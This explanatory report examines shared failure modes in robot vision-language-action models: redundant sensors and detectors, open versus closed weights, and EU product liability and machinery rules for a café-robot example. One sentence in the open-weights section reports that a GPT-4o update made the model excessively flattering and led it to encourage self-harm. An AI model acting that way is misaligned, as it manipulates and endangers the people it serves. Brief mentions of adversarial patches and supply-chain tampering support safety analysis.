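Showing the same model a second view of an object can sometimes replace consulting a second model. One of the convolutional networks misclassified 11 pictures of the digit 8, but it classified ten of them correctly after Doran and Reif rotated them by about 20 degrees. A robot could likewise move its camera before it reaches for a mug. However, Doran and Reif already knew that these 11 answers were wrong, and rotating every picture might make the network misclassify some that it had gotten right.

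### Three sensors that vote on braking

Using different sensors adds more diversity than using different networks. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW developed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. In a simplified version of the design, a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, each feed a separate neural network trained on independent data. Each of these three channels independently checks whether the car is getting too close to an obstacle, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels request it.

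If the three channels miss a pedestrian independently, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the vote fails with probability

P(vote fails) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

In the framework's worked example, the three channels miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. With an allowance for the small sample, the vote fails about 11 times in a million. Showing this by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss, a hundred times as many.

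The saving depends on the errors being independent, and the framework gives several reasons to doubt that they are. Both radar and lidar can have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Suppose one pedestrian in 100 stands still against a wall, and each sensor misses a tenth of those pedestrians. Each sensor would then miss about one pedestrian in 1,000 for this reason, which fits the test results. But both would miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, about nine times the calculated rate.

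The condition that causes a failure can also make the safe response fail. If a car loses its steering on ice and the safety system triggers a stop, the car has to brake on the same ice. A humanoid that misjudges a wet floor could slip again while trying to recover.

### Why robots can't simply vote on movements

Braking is a yes-or-no decision, while a VLA outputs continuous movements. Two models may output different movements that are both correct, for example when one moves the hand to the left of a bottle and the other to the right. Averaging the two movements would knock the bottle over.

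Taking the middle value doesn't solve this either. To avoid an obstacle, one model might raise the hand ten centimetres, another might move it ten centimetres to the left and a third might pull it back ten centimetres. In each direction, two of the outputs are zero and one is ten, so the middle value is zero and the hand stays where it is, although all three models would have moved it.

A robot's models can vote on simpler questions, such as which object is the mug or whether a person is within reach. One model can also plan the movement while others have the power to veto it. BMW's finished system works roughly this way, with one channel that combines all the sensors and plans a comfortable drive. The car switches to a safe fallback path if at least two of the separate sensor channels detect that a safety limit is broken.

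Running several large models takes time. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one high-end graphics card, π0.5 takes 77 milliseconds to plan its next movements and X-VLA takes 136. Running one after the other would take 213 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at half a metre per second would travel 11 centimetres, compared with 4 if π0.5 ran alone. A second card would avoid most of the added delay but draw more power from the robot's battery.

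The robot also needs something safe to do when its models disagree. If a robot queried the mixed pair of digit networks once a second, they would disagree about once a minute. Bloomfield and colleagues found a related problem in a self-driving golf cart. A single false braking signal brought the cart to a halt, because it couldn't speed up again until it had stopped. They proposed braking only after several signals in a row, which would prevent some false stops but delay the real ones.

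Stopping isn't always safe for a robot. If a humanoid locks its joints in the middle of a step, it starts to tip over like a falling pole:

distance off balance after t seconds = initial distance × cosh(t · √(g/h))

Here g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the height of the robot's centre of mass. If the centre of mass is one metre up and two centimetres beyond the edge of the foot, it will be 23 centimetres beyond the edge after one second. Finishing the step would be safer. An arm holding a pan of hot water should probably set it down, because cutting the power could make the arm drop it. Each response needs some control software of its own, and if the model in question also chooses where to put the pan, the fallback can be wrong in the same way.

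### Detectors that read the model's own features

A cheaper approach is to watch one model for signs of trouble. Seligmann and colleagues combine two such signs. Just before a VLA outputs a movement, its last layer holds a list of numbers, called features. The detector measures how far these are from the features it recorded on the training data:

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the current list, μ is the average list in training and Σ describes how the numbers usually vary together. The other sign is a change of plan. A VLA typically plans more steps than the robot carries out before the model plans again, so the detector can compare the unused steps with the new plan. It raises an alarm if either measure crosses its threshold.

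The team tested the detector on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts for each task and model. The score below summarises how many failures the detector catches and how many of its alarms are real. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.97 | 0.79 |

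These are useful results for a detector that slows π0.5 by only 1.3 per cent and needs no examples of failure. But on this measure, random alarms get a score equal to the model's failure rate, so X-VLA's higher scores may be partly due to it failing more often.

Seligmann and colleagues say the detector can miss failures in which the features and movements both look normal, such as when the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Misunderstood instructions are also among the errors most likely to recur in robots with different bodies. A blind spot in the vision encoder could also go undetected, because if the encoder overlooks a glass mug on a table, its features would resemble those for an ordinary bare table.

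In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead used examples of failure to train a small network, called a probe, to predict failures from the backbone features of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They trained it only on the part of each failed attempt before the mistake, so that it would recognise failures before they happened. The scores below measure how many failures the probe caught in time while raising false alarms on at most 40 per cent of successful attempts. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that raised alarms at random would score about 20.

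| Test | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| LIBERO, GR00T N1.7 | 70.5 | 47.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new kinds of skill | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| Real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 |

On new tasks with a real robot, the probe did little better than chance. The team also set limits in advance for false alarms and missed failures. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run where the method approved a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40 to 86 per cent of those runs, depending on how strict the limit was. In 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, the method approved no threshold, which is better than false reassurance but leaves the robot without a detector.

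Alarms also become less informative as robots improve. If a robot fails in a fraction π of its tasks, and the detector raises an alarm in a fraction T of failures and F of successes, then

share of alarms that are real = πT / [πT + (1 − π)F]

If a check raises an alarm on 80 per cent of failed tasks (T) and 20 per cent of successful ones (F), 80 per cent of its alarms are real for a robot that fails half the time, but only about 4 per cent are real for a robot that fails once in 100 tasks.

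A probe can catch errors when the backbone has captured information about a problem that the action expert doesn't use, but it can't recover information the backbone never captured. Robots from two brands that share a backbone and use the same kind of probe may therefore fail in the same way, with no warning from either probe.

An outside monitor avoids this dependence. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) proposes a separate monitor that can stop a learned component or replace its output with a safe value. Engineers would first have to remove any cause that could disable both the component and the monitor. For a robot, a force sensor in the fingertips could be part of such a monitor, because it detects an empty grip regardless of the camera image. The paper includes no experiments, and a fingertip sensor can't prevent the hand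 from knocking over a glass on its way to an object.

### What extra training runs can't recover

Makers with only one set of recordings might try to get different models by training several times. *Monoculture Robust Learning* shows when this works for yes-or-no classifiers. A new run may avoid errors that come from random choices during training, such as the starting weights, but will generally repeat errors that come from a gap in the data.

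For errors of the random kind, the paper proves a limit on how often k training runs on the same data all fail on an input:

P(all k fail) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

In this bound, q is the chance that one run fails on this input, and it must be below one half. ρ is the chance that training on a fresh sample of data, with the same random choices, changes the answer. If q is 0.1 and ρ is 0.01, all three runs fail together at most 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for three copies of one model. The guarantee holds for at least nine in ten data sets, but methods with such a low ρ need far more data than ordinary training.

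More runs cannot fill a gap in the recordings. If glass mugs appear in one recording in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 recordings has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. If three makers each have a separate random set of that size, the chance that all three sets lack glass mugs is 5 per cent. If the makers pool their 3,000 recordings, the chance that they all lack glass mugs is still 5 per cent, but each maker's own risk falls from 37 per cent to 5 per cent. For this kind of gap, sharing varied recordings is better than keeping them separate.

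Splitting one collection between models brings a small theoretical gain in other cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites a result that two models trained on separate halves can have a lower guaranteed rate of joint failure than one model trained on everything and used twice. Doran and Reif found no practical benefit in their digit experiment, where they trained two identical networks on half the pictures each and added their outputs. The best pair was right 99.57 per cent of the time, compared with 99.61 per cent for the best single network trained on all the pictures. They didn't report how often the two networks in a pair failed together.

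### Which differences help most

For perception errors, the evidence favours using different kinds of sensors. Cameras and lasers have different physical weaknesses, so each can do well where the other does badly. Littlewood and Miller's formula predicts that the two will fail together least often in this case. The evidence comes mainly from theory and from cars, and nobody seems to have measured the benefit for robots that run foundation models.

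Training the models on different data is the next most useful step, provided that the data come from different situations. Two halves of one collection have much the same gaps. In tests by Li and colleagues, training on recordings of cluttered rooms more than doubled π0.5's success in clutter. Using a different architecture with the same data helps less. In the digit tests, it made the models' errors less alike but didn't reduce the number that went undetected.

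Having different providers is the weakest sign that two models will make different errors, because both providers may use the same encoder or public recordings. It is still useful when a customer knows nothing else about the models, since language models from the same company share somewhat more errors than those from different companies.

Extra sensors can't correct a misunderstood instruction. If a customer asks a robot to put a mug in the sink and it takes the mug to the shelf, its cameras, lasers and touch sensors may all be working perfectly. To catch that error, the robot needs either to check the instruction with a second model trained on different examples or to ask the customer before it moves.

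## Whether open weights raise or lower the shared risk

A robot maker that wants a second model with different weaknesses can often download one for free. But if it and its competitors all download the same model, their robots will share more weaknesses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two further drawbacks of open weights: attackers can study and alter them, and a provider can't recall copies that others already have. Open weights also allow more outside testing, which may reveal blind spots. Makers can retrain an open model as deeply as they like or switch to another, and a provider has less power to change every robot quickly.

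*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the benefits of open weights depend on how much a developer shares. With the weights alone, outsiders can test a model but can't check which situations its training data lacked. Some releases also leave out parts of the system. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)* notes that Physical Intelligence didn't release the part of π0.5 that predicts the next subtask, so the open version may fail where the company's version succeeds.

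### Do free weights draw makers to one model?

Hugging Face shows how often users download a model and how many fine-tuned versions they have uploaded. The table uses figures from the π0.5 page, Hugging Face's *π₀ (Pi0) (LeRobot)*, NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.5-3B*, OpenVLA's list of models and the page of one GR00T N1.7 derivative. The SmolVLA figures are less certain because they come from an unofficial copy of Hugging Face's *smolvla base*. A dash means no figure is available.

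| Model | Date of count | Downloads in a month | Fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | June 2025 | 318,000 | — |
| SmolVLA | September 2025 | 25,344 | 631 |
| GR00T N1.5 | May 2026 | 3,704 | 41 |
| GR00T N1.7 | July 2026 | — | 83 |
| π0 | August 2026 | 26,860 | 49 |
| π0.5 | August 2026 | 21,342 | 328 |

Users have built on several open models, but many of the fine-tuned versions are experiments. One user, m3, trained a version, *GR00T N1.7*, for only 100 steps on five demonstrations to check that the software worked. deformable-bench's *GR00T N1.7*, a version for flattening T-shirts, comes with a warning that nobody has evaluated it. Robot makers also have little reason to upload the models they use in their products. The number of robot brands that use each model could therefore be much lower or higher than these counts suggest.

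Licences determine which models makers can legally put into products. NVIDIA released GR00T N1.5 for non-commercial use only, and OpenRAL's *rskill gr00t n17 libero* reports the same restriction for N1 and N1.6. N1.7 allows commercial use, and NVIDIA (2026) promotes it for factory work. The number of fine-tuned versions of N1.7 rose from 18 at the end of May to 83 in late July, although a new model would probably have attracted users under any licence. OpenVLA has the permissive MIT licence, according to its model page. π0.5 has Google's Gemma licence because it derives from PaliGemma, according to Hugging Face's *pi052 base*.

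The licence terms for open weights aren't always clear. A user who wanted to show a fine-tuned SmolVLA at a conference couldn't find a licence on the model's page (hongjianfan, in *Open source License info*). Another asked why GR00T N1.7 had one licence on GitHub and a different one on Hugging Face (hrayo712, in *License not Apache 2.0 ?*).

A licence can also help reveal a shared model. According to andrewc76 in *GR00T-N1.7-G1-AppleToPlate*, anyone who redistributes this version of N1.7 must include the notice "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos". If robot makers passed such notices on to customers, a buyer could see that two brands shared a backbone.

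A popular free model with open weights makes robots more alike if their makers would otherwise have trained their own models, but not if they would all have bought the same closed model. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison with closed alternatives, and argues that restricting access to closed models also concentrates power in a few companies.

### What attackers gain

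*SoK* classifies some attacks on VLAs as model-level, and about three-quarters of those assume full access to the model's inner workings. Open weights make such attacks much easier to develop. But most of the attacks that *SoK* lists on language and vision-language models that plan a robot's actions would still work if the weights were secret, because the attacker only needs to send inputs and observe the results (black-box access).

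A closed robot model may have an open backbone. π0.7, for example, builds on Gemma 3, which anyone can download. Adversarial patches made using only a backbone can affect some robot models built on it, so keeping only the robot-specific weights secret gives incomplete protection.

Open models also tend to have longer supply chains, which Casper and colleagues warn give more people a chance to add harmful behaviour and make it harder to establish who is responsible. Third parties have uploaded copies of OpenVLA, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and Hugging Face's SmolVLA. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with these copies, and a maker can compare a copy's files with the original's. A tampered copy would affect only the makers who used it, whereas tampering at the provider could affect every maker using the model.

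### Withdrawing and repairing a model

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI language models. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, so OpenAI returned to an earlier version. The open model gpt-oss-120b has over 3 million downloads a month, and OpenAI couldn't withdraw it in the same way because the copies are on other people's computers.

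Robot makers that repair their copies of a model late or never could cause most of the harm. Suppose ten makers use the same model, a blind spot in it causes each maker one accident a month, and a repair is ready after three months. If the provider can install the repair in every robot right away, there are 30 accidents. If the makers have their own copies, perhaps six install it at once, two install it at the end of the first year, and two never do. If the robots last five years, there are 162 accidents, and the two makers that never install the repair cause 120 of them.

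Installing a repair may also take work, because a maker that has fine-tuned the old weights might have to fine-tune the new ones and test the robot again. But a maker with open weights can correct the fault with its own recordings, without waiting for the provider.

A provider may still have some control over open models. According to andrewc76, the software fetches the backbone from NVIDIA's page whenever it loads the model. NVIDIA restricts access to that page, so it could stop some robots from restarting by withdrawing access. Users also have to share their contact details to download andrewc76's version, which would make it possible to warn them about a fault. Makers that keep a local copy of everything don't depend on NVIDIA's page, but they may miss the warning.

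Similarly, OpenVLA's example code loads whatever version is currently on the model-hosting site Hugging Face and runs the code that comes with it. If a maker used this example unchanged in a product, its robots could load a faulty update the next time they started. Open weights protect robots from a sudden central change only if the maker specifies a fixed version or stores its own copy.

### What outsiders find and who fixes it

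Outside testing does reveal weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested six models whose ordinary LIBERO scores were so similar that they gave a maker almost no reason to choose one over another. The models performed very differently when the researchers moved the camera or reworded the instructions.

*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines leading models on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household chores. The usual score depends only on where the objects end up, so a robot could hit the furniture on the way and still get full marks. The researchers argue that such scores reveal little about safety and can exaggerate performance.

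When someone finds a weakness in an open model, the repair may not reach every user. *Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes OpenVLA-OFT's much higher success on LIBERO to a better fine-tuning recipe, but the improved versions are separate models. The original OpenVLA still had 318,000 downloads a month in June 2025, nine months after its page last changed.

Public records often don't make clear whether developers have fixed a fault that outsiders reported. Around the end of 2024, a user proposed a small correction to OpenVLA's code for handling a missing input. The developers had apparently not adopted it by October 2025, judging by the unchanged number of edits on OpenVLA's page. This was a programming fault, not a blind spot, and one example can't show how developers usually respond.

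### How deeply makers retrain

Deep retraining could remove inherited blind spots, but there seems to be no count of how many derivatives retrain the vision encoder. Hugging Face's fine-tuned label doesn't show whether the encoder was retrained. andrewc76's version has that label, although its backbone is "frozen, unmodified". For *SmolVLA HSR V1*, ashley77 likewise trained only the action expert, which has 99.9 million of the model's 450 million parameters. Both developers kept the original encoder and any blind spots in it.

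Cost may encourage light fine-tuning. Jayaraj reports that Physical Intelligence's open software needs 22.5 gigabytes of graphics memory to fine-tune a small set of added parameters and 70 gigabytes to retrain the whole model. A hobbyist might have 22.5 gigabytes but not 70. An established robot maker can easily rent a larger computer, so its main obstacles are probably collecting varied recordings and testing the result.

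Switching to another open model may bring more variety. *Vision-Language-Action Models* finds that most companies train their models mainly on their own data, so the models' gaps should differ somewhat. They will differ less if the models contain related versions of SigLIP, as several do.

### Why closed models look safer than they may be

Almost all published tests of how robot models fail or can be attacked use open models. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had tried most existing attacks only on OpenVLA in simulation. Wang and colleagues excluded models that depend on a closed online service, because other researchers might not be able to repeat the tests. *Vision-Language-Action Models* leaves out systems that developers announced without describing their methods.

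Comparing the number of known faults in open and closed models is misleading if outsiders find a larger share of the faults in open ones. Suppose an open and a closed model each have 20 blind spots, and outsiders find 60 per cent of them in the open model but only 10 per cent in the closed one. The public record would then contain 12 faults in the open model and 2 in the closed one, although both have 20.

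Providers of closed models have an incentive to find faults and may find many, but customers can't tell how thorough the testing is unless the results are published. Outsiders could get better evidence by buying robots that run closed models and testing them on the same scenes as robots that run open ones. These tests would compare whole robots, so they couldn't show whether the model or the hardware caused a failure.

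### Three ways to supply ten makers

Suppose ten makers have 1,000 robots each. They could all use one closed model, all fine-tune one open model, or split into five pairs, each with a different open model. Assume each model has one blind spot, which causes one accident a month for every maker that still has it. In the table, 90 per cent of makers that use the closed model keep the blind spot because they retrain the model only lightly, compared with 50 per cent of those that use open models. As in the earlier example, repairs take an average of 3 months for the closed model and 16.2 months for the open ones.

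| | One closed model | One open model | Five open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers that keep each blind spot, on average | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Accidents before repair or retirement | 27 | 81 | 81 |
| Robots that fail if something triggers a blind spot everywhere at once | 9,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Different blind spots that could cause such an event | 1 | 1 | 5 |

With these numbers, the closed model causes the fewest accidents because the provider repairs it quickly. The five open models have the least severe worst day, though such days could come five times as often. Faults in these models might also take longer to diagnose, because only two makers report on each one.

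Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this ranking. If makers took 5.4 months on average to repair the open models, there would be as many accidents as with the closed model, and faster repairs would mean fewer. If outsiders found the blind spot before any robots went on sale, makers could prevent all the accidents. But if 90 per cent of makers kept an open model's blind spot too, openness would reduce accidents only if repairs were faster than the closed provider's.

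The advantage of five models also depends on whether they differ. If all five inherited the same blind spot from a shared encoder, a single trigger could make 5,000 robots fail, as many as with one open model. A closed provider could also make all 10,000 robots fail with one bad update if it didn't test the update on a small group first.

Several open models with unrelated encoders therefore look best for limiting harm on the worst day. It is less clear whether one open model is safer than one closed model. Frozen backbones and OpenVLA's neglected page suggest that makers may not get the full benefit of openness, but these examples are too few to settle the question.

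To settle whether open weights raise or lower the shared risk, researchers would need to know which model version each product contains, which parts its maker retrained and how many months the maker took to install each repair. They would also need to test open and closed models on the same scenes. Data on installation delays would be especially useful, because in this example the delays affect the number of accidents more than the depth of fine-tuning does.

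## Who answers for a defect in a supplied model under EU law

If robots injure people because of a fault in a shared model, EU law may require both the robot makers and the model's provider to pay compensation. In an invented example, three brands of robot that clear café tables run a base model that sometimes mistakes a child's hand for a crumpled napkin. One robot of each brand grips a child's hand and breaks a finger.

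Brand A licenses the weights and adds a little training of its own. Brand B's robots use the model through the provider's cloud service. Brand C downloaded a free copy of the weights and retrained much of the model. The accidents with brands A and C happen in Germany, and the one with brand B happens in Finland. All three robots went on sale in 2027.

### What each child can claim

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. People who claim compensation for harm from a robot don't have to show that anyone was careless. Under Article 10, they have to prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

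Article 4 counts software as a product, and recital 13 extends this to software that customers use through the cloud. Under Article 8, each child can therefore claim from the robot maker. If the model made the robot defective, the child can also claim from the model provider as the manufacturer of a defective component. Article 12 makes both companies jointly liable, so the child can demand the full sum from either one.

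| | Brand A: licensed weights | Brand B: cloud service | Brand C: free download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the robot maker liable? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the provider liable if the model is defective? | yes | yes | only if the free release was part of a commercial activity |
| Provider's likely defence | the robot's design is at fault | the robot's design is at fault | the release wasn't commercial, or C's retraining caused the fault |

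Article 11 exempts a component's manufacturer from liability if the design of the finished product caused the defect. The provider could argue that every general model makes mistakes, and that a robot working near children needs a separate way to detect hands. The makers could reply that the provider sold them the model for exactly this kind of work. The outcome would probably depend on what the provider had told the makers about the model's limits.

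A manufacturer can also normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it supplied the product. Article 11 removes this defence for software and updates that remain within the manufacturer's control. If an update to the cloud service had introduced the fault in brand B's robots, the provider would still be liable.

Brand C's position depends on Article 2, which exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, charging a price makes the supply commercial, as does collecting personal data for most purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. A university that releases a model under a permissive licence, as with OpenVLA, has a good case for the exemption. NVIDIA's position is less clear because it gives GR00T away but sells the chips that run it. A model that users may not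 put into products, such as GR00T N1.5, hardly counts as free software under the directive. If the exemption applies, the robot maker is still liable for the defect under recital 15, so brand C would have to pay alone.

### Proving that the model was at fault

Three similar accidents don't prove that the shared model is to blame, since any robot might find it hard to recognise a small hand among napkins. An expert could compare these robots with ones that run unrelated models, but the results would matter mostly for the claim against the provider. A robot maker can't defend itself just by showing that other brands' robots also grip children's hands, because under Article 7 a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect.

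Under Article 9, a child who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. Brand A may know nothing about the accidents with the other two brands, but the provider may have reports from several makers. Suing the provider as well as brand A could therefore be the only way to show the court that the accidents form a pattern. However, the provider may have no records of brand C's robots, which run a downloaded copy.

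Article 10 also helps people who can't examine a model with billions of parameters. The court presumes that a product is defective if the defendant withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A robot that grips a child's hand instead of a napkin seems to fit the last case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the child only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

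In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice allowed courts to treat a pacemaker as defective because others in the same series had a potential defect. A lawyer could argue that three copies of one base model also form a series. The argument is stronger for brand A, which hardly changed the weights, than for brand C. But the court relied on how vulnerable pacemaker patients are, and it might not apply the same reasoning to a café robot.

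### Faults that nobody could have discovered

A company can also avoid liability under Article 11 by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time. What the company knew doesn't matter. This state-of-the-art defence looks weak here, because testing a table-clearing robot with hands on the table is an obvious precaution. It would be stronger for a fault that appears only in a rare combination of lighting, wording and object position. Each published study of such combinations makes the defence harder to use, even for companies that haven't read the study.

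Finland and Luxembourg never adopted this defence under the 1985 rules, and Article 18 lets member states keep such exceptions. Brand B and its provider might therefore have to compensate a child in Finland even if the defence would protect them from the same claim in Germany.

Each country also has to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It is unclear how many of the 27 member states have done so. An injured person can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so courts in a country that misses the deadline would have to apply the older national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can. The child could still sue the robot maker under the older rules, but the claim against the provider would be less certain because lawyers long disagreed on whether those rules treated software on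 its own as a product.

### How the companies share the cost

Suppose each child is entitled to €60,000 and brand A pays its child in full. Article 14 then lets the brand seek a contribution from the provider under national law. If a court decides that the provider bears two-thirds of the responsibility, brand A gets €40,000 back.

A maker may have given up this right, because Article 12 allows it to agree not to seek a contribution from a micro or small software company. A small company has fewer than 50 staff and either a turnover or a balance sheet of at most €10 million. A provider with few staff and no revenue could therefore qualify, whatever its valuation. Such an agreement doesn't affect the child's claim, because Article 15 prevents companies from limiting an injured person's claim by contract.

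These rules give robot makers a strong reason to test a supplied model, since they may have to pay first and may not get all the money back. The rules give makers less reason to warn one another, because a maker that publicises an accident may help its competitors' customers but also gives its own customers evidence against it.

### What a robot maker has to check before selling

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the safety equipment maker Pilz (2023). Under Article 10, the robot maker is responsible for the whole machine, whoever trained the model. It must meet the regulation's health and safety requirements, document how it does so, complete the required assessment and keep the documents for at least ten years. A maker that has reason to believe a robot doesn't comply must correct, withdraw or recall it.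 If that robot also endangers people, the maker must immediately inform the authorities in every member state where it sold the robot.

*The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the farm-machinery association CEMA, describes two further requirements for machines that learn. The risk assessment has to cover how a self-evolving machine will behave after its sale, and the machine has to store data on each decision by software that performs a safety function. If the café robots' model has no safety function, the data requirement doesn't oblige them to record mistaking a hand for a napkin.

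Few detailed standards for such assessments exist yet. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to reduce their liability risk by using current technical standards and also considering the state of science and technology. This is close to the test a court would apply under the state-of-the-art defence.

Some robots may not have to meet these requirements. Article 2 excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, and it is unclear whether a humanoid that folds laundry at home is a household appliance. Article 2 also excludes machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, which could cover some test robots that run Google DeepMind's models.

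### When an outside body has to assess a learned safety function

Most makers may assess their own machines, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Another is machinery with such a system built in, though the outside body then assesses only that system.

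Whether the café robots need an outside assessment therefore depends on how they are supposed to avoid hands:

| What keeps the gripper off a hand | Does machine learning ensure a safety function? | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Only the general control model | arguably yes | probably, if the model counts as self-evolving |
| A separate learned hand detector that stops the arm | yes | for the detector only, if it counts as self-evolving |
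| A force sensor and conventional software that stop the arm | no | none for the control model |

It is also debatable whether a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale counts as self-evolving. If it doesn't, a maker could avoid outside assessment even for a learned hand detector. A maker that uses a force sensor and conventional software avoids the assessment either way. That design protects people from a fault in the model more reliably than the model alone, but nobody outside the company has to check whether the model recognises hands. A force sensor might also react only after the gripper has closed on the hand.

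A general control model is probably not a safety component under the Machinery Regulation. Article 3 requires a safety component to have a safety function and to reach the market separately. It also excludes parts that a machine needs to work, unless normal components could replace them. A robot that uses a VLA to clear tables needs the model to work. The model isn't machinery either, so its provider seems to have no duties under the regulation. Article 19 requires a maker to identify to authorities the suppliers of any products the regulation covers, but a general control model doesn't seem to be one of those products.

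### How the 2026 Omnibus changed the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes its strictest product rules on high-risk systems. Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the Act's overlap with the Machinery Regulation created confusing requirements for robots. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended both laws and moved machinery to a separate list so that the Machinery Regulation will contain most of the rules.

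The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by the later date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that makers shouldn't need two separate assessments, but that the effect depends on the requirements the Commission writes. Robots that go on sale in 2027 won't have to meet the new requirements at first.

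The published EU text also redefines "safety component" for the AI Act. The term covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, but not AI that serves only automation or convenience. By that test, the café robots' control model is a safety component under the AI Act, although it probably isn't one under the Machinery Regulation.

That alone doesn't make the model high-risk. Under the AI Act, the product must also need an outside assessment, and a café robot with a conventional stop function probably doesn't. Its control model could therefore be dangerous enough to count as a safety component and still fall outside the high-risk rules. The classification doesn't decide the children's claims, because the AI Act leaves other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety in place (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

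### What a provider has to tell robot makers

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. If the provider learns from brand A's accident that its model mistakes hands for napkins, it arguably has to add this to the documentation, which would also warn brand B. Brand C might receive no warning if it builds on a free and open-source model, because most such models are exempt from this duty.

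The Omnibus limits which parts of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems in machinery, but it doesn't mention the duties of model providers there. Those duties therefore seem to continue for models in robots. It is less certain that a robot model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines from 2025 look for models that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A common estimate of the operations needed is

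operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For OpenVLA's Llama 2 backbone, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, this gives about 8 × 10²². OpenVLA is just below the threshold, not counting its other training. A model that outputs only movements may not qualify at any size, although its backbone might.

A stronger duty applies in some other industries. Under Article 25, which the Omnibus keeps and revises, the maker of a high-risk system and its model supplier have to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. Article 25 doesn't apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and it isn't among the articles that the Commission has to carry over into the Machinery Regulation. Medical devices remain on the original list, so a surgical robot's maker could be entitled to such an agreement, while a café robot's maker using the same base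 model would have to negotiate for one.

### Does anyone have to look for the same fault in other brands?

No EU authority appears to have a duty to check whether robots of different brands share a fault because they share a model. Under Article 43 of the Machinery Regulation, a national authority that suspects a danger evaluates "the product concerned". If the fault also affects other countries, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The maker then has to correct its own robots throughout the EU. For example, a German authority could make brand A repair every robot it has sold without anyone examining brand B's robots, which use the same model.

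The German authority has powers that could lead it to the other brands. The EU's general market-surveillance law, Regulation 2019/1020, lets authorities ask companies about their supply chains and about other product models with the same technical characteristics. Brand A could name its provider, but it probably wouldn't know who the provider's other customers are. The authority would have to ask the provider, and it probably couldn't compel an answer from a company with no duties under the Machinery Regulation.

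The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models, is better placed to question the provider. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, a national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system without information about its model can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. But Article 75 isn't among the articles that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery. The Omnibus also leaves supervision of AI systems in regulated products to national authorities, even when one company makes both the model and the system. The AI Office therefore supervises the models while national authorities supervise the robots, with no clear procedure for coordinating their work.

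Accident records may not reveal a shared supplier either. Member states collect accident data under Article 6 of the Machinery Regulation, but they sort it by category of machine and report it only every five years, with the next report due in 2030. Under Article 10, a maker must report to an authority when it has reason to think its robot doesn't comply, so an accident alone doesn't create that duty. As with vehicle recalls, someone would have to know which supplier was involved in each report to see the connection.

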